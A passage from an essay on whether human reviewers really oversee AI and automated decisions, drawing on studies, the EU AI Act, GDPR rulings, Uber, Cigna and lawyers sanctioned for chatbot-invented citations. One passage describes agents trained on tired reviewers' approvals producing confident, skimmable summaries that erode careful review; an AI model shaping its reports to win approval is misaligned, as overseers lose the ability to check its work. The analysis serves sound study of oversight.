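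After six weeks, the tutors called the work boring, tiring and tedious. They did not know whether their comments changed anything, and they had good reason to wonder, because the lecturer had not yet let the comments affect the assistant. In week nine, the researchers changed the software so that tutors could:

- filter conversations, for example by length
- save conversations for later
- receive comments on their own feedback
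- share interesting cases with other tutors
- send messages to students

The researchers also used the tutors' comments to rewrite the assistant's instructions once, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing.

Tutors liked the filter because it let them choose more interesting conversations, and sharing cases gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight rated their mastery of the work higher afterwards. But the tutors still found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments mattered. They also rated it slightly less manageable than before, perhaps because the end of term was busy.

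The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed having criticised a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. Better software could reveal such contradictions, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to decide what counts as good behaviour. Until someone does, nobody can say which errors the tutors missed.

The study had eight tutors, only about three weeks of the new software and no comparison group, so it cannot establish which changes helped. It also did not measure whether the tutors found more problems. It does suggest that reviewers can lose interest within weeks if they never see any result from their work.

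### How reviewers describe their authority

For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. The six doctors among them said they made the final decisions, and one radiologist called the human "still the gold standard".

The five bank employees, by contrast, had to explain to customers the loan decisions made by software, often without knowing the reasons. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought these circumstances should count, but the software gave them little opportunity to say so. Lee and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between accountability and authority, because the employees had to answer for decisions they had not made.

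The third group worked in management or under scheduling software. A recruiting director whose team had the authority to reject the AI's recommendations said that the team usually followed them and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A restaurant worker said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after each inspection and then went back to doing what they preferred.

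Scientists also want to keep the final judgement. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 researchers. Several checked AI answers against the original publications. One early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach. Similarly, a doctor interviewed by Lee and colleagues learned to use AI tools only after developing her own judgement.

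Interviews like these can reveal who has to explain a disagreement or where the software prevents one, but they cannot measure deference. The radiologist may be right that humans make the final call, but that formal authority does not show how much the AI influences the decision. In the farming trial, many analysts considered the recommendation their own even though the agent had swayed most of their choices.

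### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's AI agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them. People who delegate work have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and build knowledge. They also lose track of what the agent is doing because it produces more plans, messages and actions than they can follow. They then rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

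Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in training, which they have not measured. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training on those approvals will produce more such summaries, which make careful review still less likely.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions that are already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them.

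The evidence supports only part of this case. The Montreal results and the tutors' boredom are consistent with a loss of attention. Lasting damage to skill is much less certain, given the results from Norway and Japan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about whether a professional can still catch an error after a year of reviewing.

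Outcomes can also improve while oversight gets worse. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, and its reviewer becomes so inattentive that the share of errors she catches drops from 60 to 20 per cent. She now misses 8 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 20. The organisation is better off on average, but it depends almost entirely on the AI. If an update or an unfamiliar kind of case pushes the error rate back to 5 per cent, she will miss 40 errors per 1,000 cases.

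### Practice, rotation and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the same in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study. They regard some change in skills as a normal result of handing over part of a job, and as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have begun to introduce safeguards for physicians' skills.

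The colonoscopy studies do not show that unaided practice preserves skill, though such practice is sensible. The Polish doctors performed 47 per cent of their later colonoscopies without AI, but their unaided detection rate still fell. The Japanese hospital kept half of its rooms free of AI, and its rate did not fall. Practising without AI on real patients may also deprive them of a useful tool. A hospital could avoid this by using old cases or simulations.

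Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This is practical for a large department but not for one doctor. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in the later period.

Breaks and rotation address attention more directly. In Montreal, the AI's benefit disappeared after the third procedure, so a hospital could test whether a break or a switch to unaided work at that point restores it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that become faster while the approval rate stays the same. This trend in one person's work on similar cases is more informative than the time spent on a single approval, but staff may reasonably see monitoring it as surveillance. They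 could also defeat the monitoring by leaving the screen open longer.

Planted errors, which Neely also recommends, measure the catch rate directly. Mitchell and colleagues would treat missed ones as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. Estimating a catch rate of 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 planted errors. If a hospital plants one in every 100 reports, a radiologist who reviews 50 reports a day would take more than eight months to see that many, and a department of ten would take less than a month. The hospital could therefore notice quickly that the department is catching fewer errors, but it would take much longer to identify which radiologist is responsible.

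Planting errors would also give radiologists more of them to find. If a tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, one planted error per 100 reports would roughly double the number. The hospital could tell a radiologist immediately whether she had caught each planted error, which is the kind of feedback the tutors never had.

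## What laws and courts count as a real human decision

The main European laws on AI and automated decisions mostly concern whether a person could intervene and whether that person's part in the decision was more than nominal. They do not expressly require a hospital, for example, to plant errors and measure how many its radiologists catch. The rules of some professions instead make whoever signs a document answerable for its contents.

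### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of outright bans, on "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

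- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

The maker of a head-scan tool could meet much of Article 14 by documenting which bleeds the tool tends to miss and letting the radiologist replace its diagnosis with her own. That would give her roughly what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The article does much less to ensure that she has the concentration or motivation to use them. It mentions automation bias but requires only that overseers can remain aware of it, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions do not prevent the bias. The article also sets no minimum for the share of the tool's errors that overseers must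 catch.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who trusts the first one's signature adds little. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum authorities, and a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest.

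Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them.

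In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise this division of labour. The provider chooses the oversight measures, including those the deployer carries out, but may know little about the workplace. For instance, the maker of the scanning tool can design a warning screen without knowing how many scans a radiologist must review in an hour. The Act does not oblige the two organisations to work together before the system goes into use, although providers must collect information about its performance afterwards. Corrêa and colleagues worry that too much of the burden then falls on the individual overseer, whom they call "the last and weakest link".

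The deployer's duty to provide "necessary support" could answer part of this criticism. A hospital that allowed 15 seconds per scan would find it hard to argue that it had supported its radiologists. But the Act sets no minimum review time, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much time is enough.

### Later dates, and no exemption for adding a reviewer

No court will decide that soon, because the EU has postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, including hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The original dates were August 2026 and August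 2027.

Older systems are generally exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft is not binding and covers only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply.

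Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that, in the Commission's view, a company cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve every output, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter approves the ranking.

Narrow exemptions cover systems that perform a minor procedural task, prepare for a human assessment, improve work that a person has already finished, or detect departures from earlier decisions. In a recruitment example from Data Protection Report, software can qualify as procedural if it writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications, but not if it works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job. The farming trial supports this distinction, since the coding agent had most of its influence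 through the choices that came before the final recommendation.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Human involvement in a decision can therefore determine whether the right applies. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

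None of this applies if a human took a real part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines cited by Corrêa and colleagues. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", and the review must be more than a "token gesture".

The EU Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

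The German court that referred the case saw a problem with this argument. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court of Justice agreed that this would let companies circumvent Article 22. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

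The Court therefore considered what largely determines the result, rather than only who formally makes the decision. It did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. A high rate of agreement between loan officers and scores does not by itself prove strong reliance, because an officer who examines payslips and debts might reach the same conclusions independently. A better test would be to give officers the same applications with different scores and see whether their decisions change.

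Corrêa and colleagues read the judgment as emphasising that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome. That fits the Court's reasoning, but the Court ruled only on when a score counts as a decision. It did not say how much work a bank employee would have to do for the bank's own decision to count as human.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, in which it examined what human reviewers had done. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income. The drivers asked for information about how Uber had made the decisions. Uber replied that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after its software flagged possible fraud.

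The court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court had also seen no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister assisted the drivers' side, notes that the ruling overturned the lower court's finding on human review.

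BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers won on this point. The ruling gave them a right to information but did not give them their jobs back, and enforcing that right took further litigation. WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed €584,000, equal to 146 days of delay at €4,000 a day.

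WageIndicator reports that the drivers in the Ola case also wanted to know about their "fraud probability score" and how the company allocated journeys. The appeal court treated several such processes at the two companies as automated decisions. An organisation can therefore have a human review dismissals and still make many other significant decisions automatically, such as who gets work.

The Kraków team may have investigated more carefully than Uber could prove. But Uber was in the best position to keep evidence, and a list of approvals would not have been enough. The company needed to show what the reviewers had examined, whether they had contacted drivers and how often they had cleared drivers the software had flagged. Such records are much better evidence of the reviewers' actual influence than a signature, but they are not conclusive, because reviewers could phone every driver and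 still ignore the answers.

### The British test

The United Kingdom has since written a similar test into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act replaced the British version of Article 22, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about what does and does not count.

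The Act also makes it easier to use solely automated decisions. Organisations can generally make significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. An employer that uses software to reject job applicants may therefore have two lawful options. It can acknowledge that the software decides and provide these safeguards, or it can avoid the duty to provide them by giving a person a meaningful, rather than nominal, role in the decision.

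Under the previous law, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, said in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (updated in 2023) that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh up the recommendation, look at all the available input data and consider other relevant factors, instead of applying the recommendation routinely. A recruiter who sees only a ranking could not meet this standard, and an employer whose recruiter can open every CV would still need evidence that she meets it.

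### The assumptions the EDPS rejects

The European Data Protection Supervisor, whose definitions of meaningful and effective oversight appeared earlier, does not interpret the law in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the full title of its TechDispatch paper. It examines what organisations and lawmakers wrongly take for granted when they rely on oversight. Besides the Polish job-seeker system and Robodebt, it gives these examples:

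| Mistaken assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| A decision is not automated if a person makes the final choice | Police in Durham, England, had the final say on custody but frequently followed a tool's risk rating |
| Overseers have authority | England's exam regulator used an algorithm in 2020 that lowered about 40% of students' grades below their teachers' predictions; its external advisers could not change it |
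| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong advice lowered the accuracy of treatment choices |
| People will make up for a weak system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a domestic-violence risk score |

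These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The Durham example is also hard to interpret, as agreement rates usually are, because officers may have reached many of the same ratings on their own. The EDPS raises the same doubt about VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing domestic violence risk, whose recommendations police followed in 95 per cent of cases.

A study of 1,400 professionals by the Commission's Joint Research Centre provides stronger evidence of the employer's influence. It tested them on hiring and lending decisions, using one AI designed to reduce bias and one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Such an overseer would meet a requirement for competence and authority but still fail to protect applicants.

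The EDPS therefore asks organisations to give reviewers enough time, decent working conditions and training that includes examples of the system's failures, and to make sure that nobody suffers for overriding it. Outside auditors should check how much reviewers depend on the system and whether reviewers should record a judgement before seeing its output. Where two people review a decision, they can work in parallel without knowing each other's answers, which is most likely to keep their errors independent.

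Airport security already routinely uses one of the other measures, the planted-error method. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and immediately tells the screener whether he or she caught them.

Checking only a sample of decisions takes less work, but the EDPS points out that the harm may already have happened by the time someone looks, and that people outside the sample get no protection. It also suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should treat the system as if it made the decisions by itself. If the law did the same, an organisation would gain nothing by adding a nominal reviewer.

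### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A system called PxDx checked the code for a test or procedure against the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's diagnosis was not among them, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject it. Internal documents showed that doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting them in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files.

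At that average, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Spending one minute on each would have taken 5,000 hours, the equivalent of about 14 doctors working full time for the two months. The doctors may have read a few files carefully, but they could not have read most of them.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool and not AI, that it covered routine, low-cost tests and procedures, and that it denied no one care because the review came after treatment. These points have some merit. If Cigna's rule was sound and the doctor's office had entered the right code, software could have applied the rule correctly without a doctor. In Tan's terms, the review would then have been a deterministic check with a human signature added.

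But a patient can have a good medical reason for a test that is not on the list, and only someone who reads the file can find it. State insurance laws and many policies require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds. The signature showed that an authorised doctor had released the rejection, but not that the doctor had considered whether the patient needed the test, which was the reason for requiring a doctor. Cigna also could not rely on patients to expose mistakes, since the documents showed that it expected only about 5 per cent of them to appeal.

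Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others continue, including one that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. The judge did not find that Cigna had broken the law.

### Lawyers who signed invented citations

American courts have been quicker to decide what a lawyer's signature means. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule predates chatbots and applies whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

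In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and received six court decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking them. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers continued to stand by the cases after the airline's lawyers could not find them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a duty to make sure their filings are accurate.

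A second lawyer or firm does not necessarily catch AI errors. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to another firm, which used it in a joint brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The court-appointed official hearing the dispute said they had nearly persuaded him. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

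Judges have also become less confident that fines work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from July 2025, the judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had added ChatGPT's citations without checking them, and the other two had put their names to filings without catching the errors.

These errors should have been much easier to catch than a missed bleed. A lawyer can look up a case in a legal database within minutes, and seeing that it is missing takes no expertise. The reviewers could have recognized the errors, but they did not check. Software that looked up every citation would have found the invented cases, though a lawyer would still have to read the real ones to see whether they supported the argument.

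Neither the lawyers' signatures nor those of Cigna's doctors proved that anyone had reviewed the work. But the lawyers' signatures made specific people liable, and every filing was read by opponents who had a strong reason to look for mistakes. Cigna's patients knew less and often had only a small bill at stake. Court records cannot show how well the threat of sanctions works overall, because they include only the invented cases that somebody noticed.

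### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably.

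He argued that such rules can make matters worse. A government that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide who goes to jail may adopt it once a judge has the final say. The judge's presence reassures the public and gives officials someone to blame, but it does not improve the algorithm.

Green proposed to reverse the burden of proof in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Second, the public would have to be able to review this justification, and a democratic process would have to approve it, before the agency could use the system. The AI Act requires less. For many high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on people's rights and describe their oversight measures before use, but they do not have to show that those measures catch errors.

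One objection is that Green underestimates overseers, since child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores when the scores were wrong. This finding counts against a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but hardly against Green's proposal, because the county could have submitted the study as its evidence. The mid-Atlantic bail court would have had more trouble providing such evidence, because most of its judges did worse than the algorithm.

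Corrêa and colleagues accept much of the evidence about human error but still consider oversight a crucial part of regulation. They argue that, besides catching errors, it gives the person affected someone who can be held to account and allows for circumstances that the software does not consider. The bank managers interviewed by Lee and colleagues wanted to take such circumstances into account but had little opportunity. This defence of oversight therefore also depends on whether a particular workplace gives the reviewer real power, and Green's demand for evidence could apply to it.

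Banks agrees that oversight policies often fail but looks for a remedy in how people work together. Professionals who get a confident answer from an AI may stop asking colleagues for advice and lose a source of the expertise that oversight requires. On this view, an agency that tested reviewers one at a time would miss part of what affects how well they do the job.

In practice, an agency may have no way to test oversight until it has a working system and real staff. It could run a pilot with planted errors, but people may behave differently once errors become rare. Waiting could also do harm if existing decisions are worse than those made with the system. The proposal would work better if approval could be temporary, with the agency reporting after a year how often reviewers caught errors and how often they overrode correct outputs. Johann Laux, whose ideas the EDPS summarises, suggests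 something similar. He would require organisations to justify their systems, publish tests of how well oversight performs, and rotate supervisors, on the assumption that any reviewer may be mistaken or biased.

### Who takes the blame

Reviewers who cannot prevent an error may still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Here the human takes the blame, which protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted by the EDPS). Elish drew on accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually in conditions they had little practice with.

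In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American accident investigators found that the driver's distraction had kept her from acting in time, but they also criticised Uber for not doing enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors concluded that the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

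The Uber operator had neglected her job, so some blame was fair. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, and research going back to Bainbridge had shown that people do this badly. The EDPS recommends that investigators ask why the system allowed the failure, rather than why the operator did not stop it.

Elish's idea applies much less well to the lawyers who filed invented cases. They chose the tool, could easily have checked its answers and had full authority to delete them. Blame is also useful in cases like theirs, because a reviewer who bears more of the loss from an error has more reason to look for it. It is less useful when reviewers expect to be blamed only for disagreeing. A doctor who fears having to defend an override can protect herself by approving everything, much as the official recommendation gave Kentucky's bail judges some protection from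 blame.

The AI Act does not settle who must compensate people for harm. A revised EU directive on product liability will help in some cases, because it treats software as a product and its maker can be liable for damage caused by a defect. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured because a scanning tool missed a bleed might have a claim against the tool's maker, even though a radiologist approved the report. The directive would not help a job applicant rejected by a hurried recruiter after a biased system ranked them last, because it covers harm such as injury and property damage.
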